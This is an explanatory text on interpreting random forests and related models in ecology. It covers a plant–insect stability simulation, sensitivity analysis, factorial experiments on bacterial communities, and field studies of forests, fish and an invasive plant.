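Plants that germinate and mature slowly spend longer in stages that an adult-eating insect cannot use. Simon and colleagues expressed this idea as a ratio of losses to density at equilibrium:

L:D = (adults eaten + seedlings eaten) / (seeds + seedlings + adults).

In a linear regression on about 5,600 runs with adult-only herbivory, the ratio explained about 45% of the variance in the largest eigenvalue. It could not account for the effect of seed production, since producing more seeds raises the ratio but makes the system more stable.

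Adding the plants' total seed output at equilibrium raised the explained variance to 95%. Simon and colleagues nevertheless rejected this model as ecologically uninformative, because seed output is mostly a direct result of the seed production rate. The equations support them. The insect's density is constant only when its gains from food equal its deaths. With the simulation's conversion rate of 0.6 and death rate of 0.2, this means

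0.6·a·A / (1 + a·h·A) = 0.2, so A = 1 / [a(3 − h)].

With an attack rate of 1 and a handling time of 0.5, adult plant density is 0.4 wherever the insect persists, no matter how fast the plants germinate, mature or set seed. Total seed output is then a linear function of the seed production rate, so when the regression used seed output to explain the rate's influence, it was in effect using the rate itself.

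The researchers replaced seed output with two flows at equilibrium, the density of seeds becoming seedlings and the density of seedlings becoming adults. These flows are strongly correlated, so the researchers used partial least squares, a regression method that first combines correlated predictors.

| Predictors, adult-only herbivory | Variance in largest eigenvalue explained | AUC for stable or unstable |
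|---|---|---|
| L:D ratio | 45% | 0.83 |
| L:D ratio and seed output | 95% | 0.98 |
| L:D ratio and the two flows | 91% | 0.98 |
| Random forest using the rates | not given | 0.98 |

Larger flows were associated with more stability, although higher germination and maturation rates reduced it. Simon and colleagues resolve this apparent contradiction by distinguishing two causes of large flows. If each seed and seedling develops faster, plants leave the protected stages sooner and the insect eats them, which leads to boom-and-bust cycles. If adults produce more seeds, the young stages fill up and crowding slows their development. The seeds and seedlings then form a reserve that steadily replaces the adults the insect eats, so the populations fall less in each cycle. With enough seed production, the oscillations disappear.

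### Why the effect of seed production reverses

An insect that ate only seedlings almost never caused oscillations, and did so only at higher handling times. Eating seedlings reduces the number of plants that go on to reproduce, which limits the insect's future food supply.

This changed when the insect also attacked adults, even weakly. With an attack rate of 1.0 on seedlings and 0.2 on adults, many runs oscillated, and higher seed production made stability less likely. Seedlings were no longer a protected reserve, so more seeds meant more food for the insect at two stages. In the regression, both flows switched from stabilising to destabilising.

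When the insect attacked mainly adults (1.0) and seedlings only weakly (0.2), higher seed production again reduced stability. Slow germination still increased stability, but so did fast maturation, because plants then spent longer as seeds, which the insect does not eat, and passed quickly through the vulnerable seedling stage. At equilibrium, the equations show that the flow into the seedling stage exceeds the flow out of it by the density of seedlings that the insect eats or that die from other causes, so a small difference between the flows means that few seedlings are lost.

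Within these two diets, regressions on the three quantities explained 97% and 99% of the variance in the largest eigenvalue and predicted stability with an AUC of 0.99, slightly above the forests' 0.98. The forests predicted the eigenvalue itself much more accurately, with typical errors of 0.0001 and 0.0002, compared with 0.002 and 0.003 for the regressions.

### What the forest contributed

The forest's features were the five rates in the simulation's equations, so each was a cause of the outcome. The researchers set the rates independently of each other, which ruled out confounding and meant that every combination occurred in the data. Partial dependence could therefore show the causal effect of a rate on the simulated outcome.

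However, the explanation came from Simon and colleagues, not the forest. The forest never received the L:D ratio or the flows as features. The researchers came up with these by looking at the plots and working out from the equations how changing each rate would affect the plants and the insect. They also built on *Stage-structured ontogeny in resource populations generates non-additive stabilizing and de-stabilizing forces* (Glaum and Vandermeer, 2021), which had developed the framework for the plant stages and reported that herbivores cause different population fluctuations depending on which stage they eat. This probably made it easier to see that dividing the runs by the insect's diet would be useful.

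In principle, the researchers could have made some of the plots without a forest. On a complete grid, every pair of germination and maturation rates occurs with the same combinations of the other rates, so averaging the simulated outcomes for each pair gives the joint partial dependence directly. The forest helped the researchers choose which rates to plot and detected interactions without anyone having to specify them. Simon and colleagues later confirmed the interactions with generalised additive models, which fit smooth curves but require the user to choose which interactions to include.

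Running a complete grid soon becomes impossible as a simulation gains inputs. Testing ten values of each rate takes 100,000 runs with five rates, but would take 10²⁰ with 20. With so many inputs, researchers have to run a sample of the combinations and use a statistical model to estimate the results of the rest.

### Comparison with global sensitivity analysis

Modellers had methods for studying simulations long before they used random forests. The simplest is local sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time by a small amount from its default. Global sensitivity analysis varies all inputs together across their plausible ranges.

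The choice between local and global sensitivity analysis can change the conclusion. *Macroalgae size refuge from herbivory promotes alternative stable states on coral reefs* (Briggs, Adam and colleagues, 2018) simulates a reef where coral competes with seaweed that fish can eat only when it is young. It examines which inputs determine whether the reef can remain in either a coral-dominated or a seaweed-dominated state under the same level of grazing. Local analysis pointed to the growth and death rates of mature seaweed, but global analysis ranked the death rate of coral and the speed at which seaweed becomes too mature for fish to eat highest. The model's response to the growth of mature seaweed was exceptionally strong at the default setting.

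The best-known global measures are Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the output Y among the inputs. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, gives the two main ones as

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The first-order index Sᵢ is the share of the output variance due to input i acting alone. The total index Tᵢ also includes all of input i's interactions with other inputs. In the earlier predator–prey example, where the output is x₁ × x₂ and each input has mean 3 and variance 1, the first-order index of predators is 9/19, or 47%, and the total index is 10/19, or 53%. The difference is the interaction's share, 1/19, which equals H² here because there are only two inputs.

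Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) explain in *MDA for random forests* that permutation importance converges to twice the total index times the output variance if the inputs are independent. For the predator–prey example, this gives 20, the same value as shuffling. If the inputs are dependent, an additional term distorts the result. An importance score therefore has a clear meaning for a simulation whose inputs are varied independently, but not for most field data.

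*Global sensitivity analysis for complex ecological models* (Harper, Stella and Fremier, 2011) recommended random forests for analysing ecological simulations, using a model of cottonwood trees as an example. One advantage is that a forest can use fewer simulation runs. Standard estimates of Sobol indices require n × (k + 2) runs in a special design, where n is the base sample size and k is the number of inputs. For five inputs and a base sample of 10,000, that is 70,000 runs, whereas a forest could use the 10,000 alone.

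Random forests and Sobol indices often rank inputs similarly. In the reef simulation, the forest and both Sobol indices agreed on the two most important inputs, and the forest's full ranking was closer to the total index than to the first-order one. But the total index ranked three other inputs higher than the forest did, and these were the inputs whose local effects varied most between settings. *Tree-based ensemble methods for sensitivity analysis of environmental models* (Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel, 2018) compared the methods on a 19-input simulation of swine flu. The Sobol ranking needed more than 150,000 runs to stabilise. Extra-Trees, a variant of random forests that also randomises the thresholds of its splits, gave a largely stable ranking after about 10,000. Ordinary random forests approximated the total indices less accurately than Extra-Trees.

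Sobol indices would not have given Simon and colleagues their explanation either, because a ranking shows that seed production matters but not why its effect reverses. Their threshold plots resemble Monte Carlo filtering, another sensitivity analysis technique, which sorts runs by whether the output falls in a region of interest to find the inputs responsible. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues argue in *Position Paper* (2023) that interpreting machine learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that machine learning researchers have sometimes reinvented its methods.

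### Emulators of larger simulations

An emulator is a statistical surrogate for a simulation. Prowse, Bradshaw and colleagues (2016), in *An efficient protocol for the global sensitivity analysis of stochastic ecological models*, tested several on a simulation with 20 inputs, in which people reintroduce a threatened species to a site with predators and disease. Births, deaths and infections were partly random, so the same inputs could give different results. They found that trying more combinations of inputs was better than the usual practice of repeating each combination many times. Boosted trees explained 68% of the variance in population growth at new combinations when 100,000 runs were divided among 100 combinations, and 95% when each run used a different combination.

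An emulator adds its own errors to the analysis. *Surrogate-based global sensitivity analysis with statistical guarantees via floodgate* (2022) warns that sensitivities calculated from an emulator may not match those of the original simulation. The results also depend on the choice of emulator and interpretation tool. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), most inputs looked important according to SHAP values from a nearest-neighbour model, but fewer did according to a random forest's importance scores.

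Prowse and colleagues point out that even a perfect emulator gives results that depend on the chosen parameter ranges. Simon and colleagues took the ranges for the plant rates from data but chose those for the attack rates by judgement. A narrower range of attack rates would probably have made the plant rates look more important, even with the same equations.

### How far the explanation holds

The three quantities' accuracy in predicting stability is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it seems, because they come from the same equilibria as the stability measure. At equilibrium, the total density of plants eaten is always one third of the insect density, so the L:D ratio is the number of insects per plant divided by three. With adult-only herbivory, the three quantities determine all four equilibrium densities, which in turn determine the rates of germination, maturation and seed production.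 The quantities therefore contain the same information as the three rates that varied in those runs, and a flexible enough model would predict stability perfectly from either set.

The regressions also show that a simple linear formula works well once the rates have been converted into these quantities. This makes the results easier to understand, but other conversions might work equally well and suggest a different explanation. The choice of quantities depends heavily on judgement. Seed output was rejected in favour of the two flows, yet at equilibrium it equals the flow of germinating seeds plus the seeds that die, so it is closely related to one of its replacements.

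The formula needs different coefficients for different diets. Simon and colleagues fitted it separately for each combination of attack rates and obtained a mean AUC of 0.99. When they fitted one regression to all the diets together, the mean AUC fell to 0.91, well below the forest's 0.998. This is probably because the effects of the flows change sign with the insect's diet, which a linear formula without interactions cannot represent. The verbal explanation does include this change, so it is more general than the regression used to test it.

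Changing the simulation would be a more direct test. Briggs and colleagues did this for their reef and found alternative stable states in about 6% of the input combinations when fish could eat seaweed of any age, and in 75% when mature seaweed was safe. A similar test for the plants could remove the effect of crowding on maturation and check whether seed production still stabilised the system. Simon and colleagues did repeat their analysis with different strengths of crowding and different handling times, and the results were generally similar except when the insect handled seedlings faster than adults.

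None of these tests can show that the mechanism operates in nature. The simulation has one specialised insect and constant death rates, and other assumptions can lead to different conclusions about the effects of life stages. Simon and colleagues cite work by Rudolf and Lafferty in which changes in diet during development destabilised food webs. In de Roos's (2021) models, by contrast, differences between juveniles and adults in feeding and predation risk allowed larger and more complex communities to persist. Giménez-Romero and colleagues found that predation between life stages promotes stability while competition between them reduces it.

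Field ecologists could test the explanation's prediction that raising seed production should dampen an insect's population cycles if the insect eats only adult plants, but make cycles more likely if it also eats seedlings.

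## Comparing a diagnostic with measured interactions among bacteria

Ecologists can seldom add and remove every species in a field, but they can grow every combination of a few bacteria in a laboratory. They can then measure how each species changes the effects of the others and check an interpretation tool against the results. Ishizawa, Noguchi and colleagues (2025) did this for the H-statistic, Friedman and Popescu's measure of interaction, in *Decoding emergent properties of microbial community functions through subcommunity observations*. Their forests learned from living communities whose interactions nobody had specified in advance, unlike those of Simon and colleagues, which learned from a simulation.

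### Nine strains and 256 communities

The bacteria came from vegetable garden soil in Japan. The researchers grew them on aniline, a toxic chemical used to make dyes and pesticides, and isolated nine strains. Only one, a strain of *Caballeronia*, could break down aniline by itself. Genetic evidence suggests that it converts aniline into catechol, which several of the other bacteria can also consume.

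Every community contained this degrader. Each of the other eight strains was either present or absent, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The researchers grew four replicates of each combination in tiny wells, with aniline as the only source of carbon and energy. For 72 hours they recorded the fluorescence of a dye that bacteria convert as they respire, and used the area under the fluorescence curve to measure the community's activity.

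The dye is a proxy for aniline degradation. In preliminary tests, its readings correlated at 0.77 with chemical measurements of degradation. The two probably differ because bacteria that consume catechol and later breakdown products also convert the dye. A strain could therefore raise the reading without speeding up aniline degradation.

### Measured effects and interactions

For each added strain, 128 pairs of communities differ only in whether that strain is present. The difference in activity within a pair is the strain's functional effect in that setting. Ishizawa and colleagues averaged these effects over all 40,320 orders in which the eight strains could join the degrader. The average is the strain's Shapley value, calculated by the same rule as a SHAP value but from measured activity instead of a model's predictions. The *Pseudomonas* strain Pse033 increased activity the most, while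 the *Achromobacter* strain Ach031 and the *Sphingomonas* strain Sph034 reduced it.

The functional interaction between two strains is the change in one strain's mean effect when the other is present. It equals

Iᵢⱼ = average of [y(both) − y(i only) − y(j only) + y(neither)],

where y is activity and the average runs over the 64 possible combinations of the other six strains. For example, Sph034 had almost no effect when Pse033 was absent but reduced activity when it was present. Of the 28 pairs, ten had significant negative interactions and three had significant positive ones. At the 5% level used, one or two would be expected by chance. Pse033 interacted negatively with six other strains, even though it was the most helpful strain on average.

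The researchers decided which strains went into each well, so no confounder could link a strain's presence to the community's activity. The measured values are therefore estimates of causal interactions, averaged over the possible companion strains and on the scale of the dye measurement.

### Good predictions, missing interactions

The random forests had eight features, the presence or absence of each added strain. Ishizawa and colleagues trained them on communities of a single size and tested them on the 163 communities with five to nine members. If a test community was also in the training data, they removed it and retrained the forest before predicting it. They then calculated H for every pair of strains and correlated it with the strength of the measured interactions.

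| Members in training communities, including the degrader | Number of communities | Correlation of predicted and measured activity | Correlation of H and measured interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 8 | 0.49 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Three | 28 | 0.78 | 0.40–0.45 |
| Four | 56 | about 0.80 | 0.40–0.45 |
| Two to four, pooled | 92 | not given | 0.71 |
| Five | 70 | no substantial gain over three | 0.20 (not significant) |
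| Six | 56 | no substantial gain over three | 0.14 (not significant) |

Forests trained on five-member communities still predicted activity well, but their H values no longer matched the measured interactions. The predictions alone would not have revealed this mismatch.

Permutation importance was more reliable. In the forests trained on three, four or five members, it consistently ranked Ach031 and Pse033 as the most influential strains, and its full ranking closely matched the ranking by Shapley values. So a forest can identify the important species even when it is wrong about which of them interact.

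With only 28 pairs, these correlations are imprecise. An approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.20 is −0.19 to 0.53, so the drop from three or four members to five could be partly chance. The interval for 0.71 is 0.46 to 0.86, which makes the contrast with the pooled forest more convincing. But the measured interactions were averages over all 256 communities, including the 92 that trained this forest, so the comparison was not fully independent. A correlation of 0.71 also leaves about half of the variation in interaction strength unexplained.

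H has no sign, so it could not have shown that most of the significant interactions were negative. Someone choosing strains to clean up aniline would need to know that.

### What communities of one size can reveal

Each two-member community contains the degrader and only one added strain. Data from these communities can show how each strain affects the degrader's performance, but not how the added strains interact with each other, so any H value above zero comes from how the forest extrapolates.

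Larger communities do contain pairs of added strains, but a fixed community size ties the features together. Let xᵢ be 1 if added strain i is present and 0 if it is absent. Every five-member community contains four added strains, so

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈ = 4.

Multiplying both sides by x₁, and using the fact that x₁² = x₁, gives

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + … + x₁x₈ = 3x₁.

Suppose that strain 1 either always adds 3 units of activity, or adds nothing by itself but 1 unit for each other added strain present. It has no interactions in the first case and seven in the second. In a five-member community, it is always with three other added strains, so it adds 3 units in both cases. No algorithm could distinguish the two cases from five-member communities alone, however many replicates there were. Four-member communities would distinguish them, because the strain would add 3 units in the first case and 2 in the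 second.

This problem is easy to overlook because the presences of any two strains correlate at only −1/7. A model with an intercept, eight separate effects and 28 pairwise interactions has 37 coefficients. Data from communities of a single size, from three to seven members, can determine at most 28 independent combinations of these coefficients. Pooling communities of two, three and four members determines all 37, which may help explain why the pooled forest did best, although it also had more training data. The study's public data would allow a fairer comparison between a forest trained on 70 communities of mixed sizes and one trained on the 70 five-member communities.

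The tie between features is equally strong in three- and five-member communities, so it does not explain why agreement was lower at five. More likely, agreement was lower because more interactions overlap in each measurement, since a five-member community contains six pairs of added strains and a three-member community contains only one. Ishizawa and colleagues similarly suggest that influential pairs are statistically harder to identify in complex communities. Calculating H may add to the problem, because its partial dependences require a forest trained only on five-member communities to make predictions for communities of three to seven members.

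Ishizawa and colleagues conclude that communities of three or four species offer the best balance between prediction and interpretation. But such small communities may not be enough for a larger pool of species. In *Recurrent neural networks enable design of multifunctional synthetic human gut microbiome dynamics*, Baranwal, Clark and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 624 simulated communities of up to six species, drawn from a pool of 25. Its predictions for communities of ten or more species were systematically biased until the researchers added 100 communities of 11 or 19 species to the training data. Mixing community sizes therefore seems safer than using one size.

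### Why prediction did not need the interactions

Microbiologists call the relationship between the species in a community and what the community does a composition–function landscape. Skwara, Gowda and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically learning the functional landscape of microbial communities*, described such landscapes with a regression,

y = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …,

where y is the function of interest, such as the amount of butyrate produced. The x values are 1 for species that are present and −1 for those that are absent, so that βᵢ reflects a species' average effect across communities. Across six data sets, regressions with separate and pairwise effects explained about 80% of the variance in communities left out of the fitting. In most of the data sets, the separate effects alone explained more than half.

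One data set included all 63 combinations of six species growing on the sugar xylose, so Skwara and colleagues could divide its variance exactly. The species' separate effects accounted for about 78%, pairwise interactions for 16% and interactions among three or more species for 6%. A model of this landscape without interactions could therefore reach a correlation of √0.78, or 0.88, with the measured function. If the aniline landscape is similar, a forest could predict its activity well even if it learned little about the interactions.

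Large communities can also be predictable because one environmental variable dominates. *Emergent predictability in microbial ecosystems* (2024) examines gut communities whose bacteria produce butyrate, acetate, succinate and lactate. In its data, a single axis captured 73% of the variation in these four products among species-rich communities, compared with 41% among species-poor ones, and was strongly correlated with acidity. A model could exploit such a pattern without representing how particular species affect each other.

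Skwara and colleagues found more complex landscapes when they simulated chains of reactions in which different species carry out different steps. The end product of such a chain may appear only if several species are present together. When the shortest chain had more than four steps, separate and pairwise effects explained less than half of the variance. The researchers also expect their method to work poorly when many species can perform the same function.

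In the aniline experiment, only the degrader could start breaking down aniline, so the effects of the added strains on aniline use should depend heavily on it. H could not detect this interaction because the experiment was designed with the degrader in every community, and the degrader was not a feature.

### From a functional interaction to a mechanism

A measured interaction does not show what the bacteria do to each other. In *Full factorial construction of synthetic microbial communities*, Diaz-Colunga, Catalan and colleagues (2026) likewise describe functional interactions as statistical rather than biological.

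Two strains can interact negatively without affecting each other directly. Suppose the degrader alone uses 40% of the aniline, and adding either of two helper strains raises this to 80%. Together, the helpers cannot raise it above 100%, so their interaction is at most 100 − 80 − 80 + 40 = −20 percentage points. The helpers might do nothing except supply the degrader with different vitamins.

In many microbial communities, adding a species helps most when the existing community performs poorly and helps less, or does harm, when it performs well. Researchers call this pattern global epistasis. *Global epistasis in ecosystems arises from resource constraints* shows how competition for a shared resource can produce it. Ishizawa and colleagues found the same pattern in their data and think it reflects both the strains' overlapping roles and complex networks of interactions.

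The researchers also looked at whether strains changed the community's activity by changing the degrader's growth. The degrader carried a gene for a fluorescent protein, which let them track its growth separately from the community's activity. For Ach031, Pse033 and two other strains, the more the strain changed the degrader's growth in a community, the more it tended to change that community's activity. This suggests that these strains act largely by helping or hindering the degrader. Ach031 and Pse033, which had the strongest correlations, also each had nearly the same effect regardless of which other strains were present. The remaining four strains showed weak or no correlations, and their effects varied widely between communities, so they probably act in other ways, such as by consuming catechol.

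These results narrow down the possible mechanisms but do not show which ones operate. For example, Pse033 could promote the degrader's growth by removing a toxic product or by supplying a nutrient. Ishizawa and colleagues did not try to determine the biochemical mechanisms. Doing so would require measuring the substances that the strains release and consume, or testing mutants that lack a particular pathway.

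An average interaction can also hide differences between communities. Diaz-Colunga and colleagues grew all 256 combinations of eight strains of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and measured the cloudiness of each culture as the community's function. The interaction between two strains often depended strongly on which other strains were present. In the cloudiest community, which had three strains, all the pairwise interactions were negative, but a positive three-way interaction compensated for them. Two other communities were almost as cloudy, so this one may have ranked first by chance.

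They also mixed eight food colourings in every combination to estimate how much apparent interaction their pipetting could create. The colourings should not interact, but the mixtures differed from the sum of their components by an average of 5.8%. The bacterial cultures deviated much more. Some of that deviation could still come from using cloudiness as the measure, because it is proportional to the amount of bacteria only at low densities.

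*Learning the mechanism of collective microbial function via random community-media pairing* proposes growing each random community in the used medium of another, which contains whatever the earlier bacteria left behind. In a model-based analysis, regression on such data could assign species to the correct steps of a reaction pathway. This design separates the effect of what a species releases from the effect of its presence, which a list of the species in each well cannot do.

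### Experiments that test a model's explanation

Most pools of species are too large to grow in every combination, so researchers can train a model on some combinations and test its implications in new experiments. Emmenegger, Massoni and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying microbiota community patterns important for plant protection using synthetic communities*, did this with bacteria that protect the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* from a leaf disease. They tested 136 random communities of exactly five strains from a pool of 35, then trained random forests and penalised regressions to predict how well each community suppressed the pathogen. The models correctly classified 84–93% of 70 new communities as protective or not.

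The models ranked the same three strains as most important. Each of these, applied to plants on its own, reduced the pathogen about 100-fold. Of four randomly chosen strains, only one had a significant effect, a reduction of less than tenfold. The experiment thus confirmed that the highly ranked strains protect plants.

The screen was less suited to finding interactions, because each strain occurred in about 20 communities but a given pair would occur together in only about two. The researchers found one protective pair by looking for communities that suppressed the pathogen without any of the top three strains. All four such communities contained a particular *Rhizobium* strain, and three also contained an *Arthrobacter* strain. A new experiment showed that the two together reduced the pathogen about ten times as much as either did alone.

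The choice of scale also matters for another pair, two of the top three strains. Each strain alone reduced the pathogen about 100-fold, and together they reduced it about 10,000-fold. Emmenegger and colleagues call this synergy, but the strains barely interact on a logarithmic scale, where their combined effect is roughly the sum of their separate effects.

Yousef, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic interactions inform rational design of synthetic microbial communities for bioremediation*, tested a landscape regression on communities that break down bisphenol A, a toxic industrial chemical. They measured 70 communities made from 16 bacterial isolates at five concentrations. They then used the regression for 100 parts per million to design ten new communities, some expected to perform well and others poorly. Predicted and measured performance had a correlation of 0.53. At 60 parts per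 million, the isolates with the most favourable individual effects in the regression also degraded the chemical faster when grown alone.

The pairwise interactions had no equally direct test. The regression had 136 coefficients but only 70 communities to estimate them from, so the estimates depended partly on a penalty that shrinks coefficients towards zero. Yousef and colleagues found that the estimated interactions varied more widely at 150 parts per million than at 60, and concluded that interactions matter more as toxicity rises. But the penalty was also weaker at 150 (17 compared with 82), which could explain part of the difference.

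Other results from the same experiment support the conclusion without relying on the coefficients. At 150 parts per million, no isolate could degrade the chemical alone, but a few communities partly degraded it. Even at 60 parts per million, six isolates failed to degrade it individually but succeeded when mixed together. An interaction measured at one concentration may therefore be weaker or absent at another, and the aniline experiment used only one concentration.

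Researchers can also use an experiment to check a model trained on wild populations. In *Machine learning reveals biocontrol agents shaping disease outcome in natural Arabidopsis populations*, researchers used a model of the microbes on wild plants to identify the yeast *Cystofilobasidium* as a possible defence against the plant pathogen *Albugo*. A laboratory community of 15 common microbes moderately reduced infection, and adding the yeast reduced it further. This is evidence that the yeast reduces infection in that community, but its effect could differ in the much more diverse communities on wild plants.

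## Explanations drawn from field observations

Most ecologists who interpret black-box models work with field observations. They do not know the equations that produced the data, and they cannot test every combination of causes in a laboratory. They can check whether a model predicts held-out records and whether its explanation agrees with what biologists already know, but a wrong explanation can pass both checks.

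### Paintings as predictors

Fourcade and colleagues (2018), in *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, used paintings as predictors in species distribution models to warn ecologists about how they choose features and judge accuracy. A painting laid over a map gives every site a colour that has nothing to do with its ecology, yet the paintings predicted where species lived. An interpretation tool applied to such a model would still rank the colours by importance, draw a response curve for each and calculate how strongly they interact.

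Such predictions are possible because of spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to be alike. Neighbouring points in a painting usually have similar colours, and neighbouring sites often have the same species. Ordinary cross-validation splits the sites at random, so most test sites have close neighbours in the training data. If 60% of the sites are used for training, there is a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) that at least one of a test site's five nearest neighbours is among them. A flexible model can learn which colours occur in the part of the map where the species lives, then predict that the species is present at test sites with similar colours.

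Splitting sites at random into training and test data is a fair test if the aim is to fill gaps between surveyed sites, but it does not show whether the relationships in the model hold anywhere else. To test that, researchers use block cross-validation, in which they divide the map into blocks and test the model on whole blocks left out of the training. A model that uses the colours of a painting as predictors should do badly in this test, because a colour that coincides with a species in one region would do so in another only by chance. The blocks have to be larger than the distance over which conditions stay similar, or the test sites will still have close neighbours in the training data.

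Block cross-validation cannot identify every feature that has no causal effect. Accurate predictions in new blocks are evidence that an association is widespread, but a confounder can produce such an association. For example, soil moisture produces one between moss and plant growth.

Accuracy scores can be very high when researchers ignore spatial autocorrelation. In *Explainable artificial intelligence enhances the ecological interpretability*, Ryo, Angelov and colleagues (2021) used climate features to train a random forest to distinguish places with records of African elephants from 10,000 random background points. The AUC was 0.98 on the 30% of the data held out from training. The researchers meant this only as a demonstration of interpretation tools and state that they did not consider spatial autocorrelation.

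### Interactions in European forests

Forzieri, Girardello and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent vulnerability to climate-driven disturbances in European forests*, studied how much biomass forests lose to fires, storms and insect outbreaks. They used 15,818 records of fires and 89,743 of storm damage in Europe. No comparable European database of insect damage existed, so they used 50,777 records from the United States. They used satellite data to estimate the outcome, which was the share of a forest patch's biomass lost. The features described the forest, climate and landscape.

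Their random forests explained 34–49% of the variance in the test data, depending on the type of disturbance. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of each year's records to training. A single storm can damage many neighbouring patches, so patches damaged by the same storm would have ended up in both the training and test data. To reduce spatial dependence, the researchers averaged records with similar environmental conditions, but they did this within each set and did not separate the sets geographically. The models would therefore probably predict less well in a region with no records.

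Forzieri and colleagues measured interactions with the H-statistic, averaged over pairs of features, and obtained values of 13–16% for the three types of disturbance. Interactions also raised the highest prediction in the joint partial dependence of two features by 3–7% on average, and by up to 25% for some pairs, compared with the highest prediction expected from their separate curves. They concluded that interactions between climate and other factors had made forests more vulnerable.

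These averages are not shares of the variation in predicted biomass loss, because each pairwise H has its own denominator. If the software reported H instead of H², squaring the values would reduce them to about 2–3%. The researchers also calculated H at 50 evenly spaced points along each feature's range. Rare extremes therefore counted as much as common conditions, although the models had little data on them.

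Comparing peaks is likely to show amplification even if the interaction is only noise. Suppose the interaction term consists of random errors that average zero. These errors are as likely to lower the prediction at the additive peak as to raise it, but if they lower it, another combination with a similar prediction can become the new peak. The highest prediction therefore rises on average. The researchers could have checked for this by repeating the calculation on models trained on data without true interactions, as Friedman and Popescu do for H.

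Tree species could also produce an interaction between climate and biomass. For example, storms might do more damage to high-biomass forests in cold regions because the species that grow there have shallow roots. In that case, temperature would only indicate which species are present, and warming a forest would not change the effect of its biomass until other species replaced the existing ones. Forzieri and colleagues fit separate models for four broad types of forest, but spruce and pine both belong to the needle-leaved evergreen type. They acknowledge that they had no systematic data on species composition, so they could not test this explanation.

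#### Warming and insect damage

The paper's most prominent causal claim concerns insects. In the abstract, the researchers attribute a rising trend in forest vulnerability to "a warming-induced reduction in plant defence mechanisms". They used their models to estimate vulnerability for every year from 1979 to 2018, and found that vulnerability to insects rose by 0.088 percentage points a year, or about 3.5 points in total. Temperature was the dominant factor in 91% of the area.

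However, only the climate features changed from year to year in this calculation. Forest and landscape features stayed at their 2009–2018 averages because historical data were lacking. The calculation could therefore attribute the trend only to climate, even if forests had become more vulnerable as they aged or grew denser. Climate features accounted for only 8% of the local sensitivity of insect damage, compared with more than 60% for forest features, so changes in the forests could have had a large effect on the trend.

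If warming did increase the damage, it may have done so without weakening the trees. Warm weather also speeds up insect development and helps more insects survive, as the researchers point out. Weaker trees and more numerous insects would produce the same curve of biomass loss against temperature, so distinguishing them would require data on insect numbers and on tree defences, such as resin production. The researchers tested neither explanation, and the body of the paper presents weakened defences as a hypothesis. They also had no data on insect damage in Europe to check the American model's predictions.

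### Natural and human influences on Swiss fish

Waldock, Wegscheider and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing the geography of human impacts on species' natural distribution*, used SHAP values to estimate where people have made rivers less suitable for fish. They trained a random forest for each of nine species on combined surveys of 3,216 sites in Switzerland from 2010 to 2023. They tested the models with spatial blocks of 10 kilometres, the distance over which environmental conditions in their data were similar. The AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 across species.

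The method divides the features into natural factors, such as temperature and river discharge, and threats, such as urban land and barriers that disconnect parts of a river. If the SHAP values of the natural factors at a place add up to more than zero, the place belongs to the species' expected distribution. Places within this area where threats have negative SHAP values form what Waldock and colleagues call its shadow distribution. For example, if natural factors raise the predicted suitability by 0.20 and threats lower it by 0.15, the place is in the shadow distribution. Conservationists might restore such a place, but they could overlook it on an ordinary map of predicted suitability.

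The results for the spirlin, a small river fish, show why local explanations can be more useful than a single ranking. Poor connectivity was the most important threat overall, but it had a negative effect on predictions in only 15% of the expected distribution. Most of the poorly connected rivers were naturally unsuitable for the spirlin. A lack of floodplains had a negative effect in 62% of the expected distribution, urban land in 57% and artificially modified channels in 47%. A manager who looked only at overall importance might have removed barriers where few spirlin would benefit.

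The abstract reports negative impacts of threats at 88% of locations within the species' niches. This figure counts every location where at least one threat has a negative SHAP value. SHAP values measure differences from the average prediction, not from an undisturbed river. Suppose four threats each have negative values at half of all locations, independently. Then 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, of locations would have at least one negative value, even if people had barely affected any river. When Waldock and colleagues added up the positive and negative values of all the threats, the total was negative in only 23% of the expected distribution, averaged over the species.

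To estimate how much suitability people had removed, the researchers had to assume what a river without threats would look like. For their main estimate, they replaced the SHAP value of each threat with one close to the best found anywhere, and concluded that suitability was on average 24% below the level expected without threats. Less optimistic assumptions, such as replacing negative values with zero, gave smaller losses but similar patterns on the maps. The results are therefore better evidence of where losses are greatest than of how large they are.

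#### Confounding between threats

Waldock and colleagues took more care over confounding than most studies of this kind. Eight of their candidate features, including urban land and farm pollution, were strongly related to elevation, slope, discharge or distance to a lake. They removed the part of each feature that these four variables could predict. They then kept only urban land and channel modification, because the others did not have biologically realistic relationships with the fish. This may have removed misleading features, but because the remaining features were chosen for their plausible responses, those responses are not independent evidence for the model.

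The data still could not separate threats that occur together. A hydropower dam blocks migrating fish and changes the river's flow. The models had a feature for connectivity but none for altered flow, so they could have attributed the effect of flow to connectivity. The SHAP values would be negative whether the blocked route or the altered flow harmed the fish, but a fish ladder would restore only the connection. Urban land could also stand in for wastewater pollution. The researchers list pollution and hydropower among the missing variables and say that such explanations do not necessarily imply causality. They propose testing the results by changing threats in the field.

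### Cold winters and water hyacinth

Water hyacinth is a floating plant that has invaded lakes and reservoirs in South Africa. In *An earth observation and explainable machine learning approach for determining the drivers*, Singh, Rosman and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest to predict which of about 248,000 water bodies had it. The final model used 82 features of climate, land cover and human activity. They tested it with blocks of one degree (about 111 kilometres), a size chosen for practical reasons. Of the water bodies it classified as invaded, 89% had that label in the data. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing, was 0.69.

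According to the SHAP values, the minimum temperature of the coldest month was the most important feature. Its contribution rose sharply at about 2.5 °C and again at about 5 °C. The researchers note that these thresholds agree with experiments on the plant's cold tolerance, and they take this as support for SHAP explanations.

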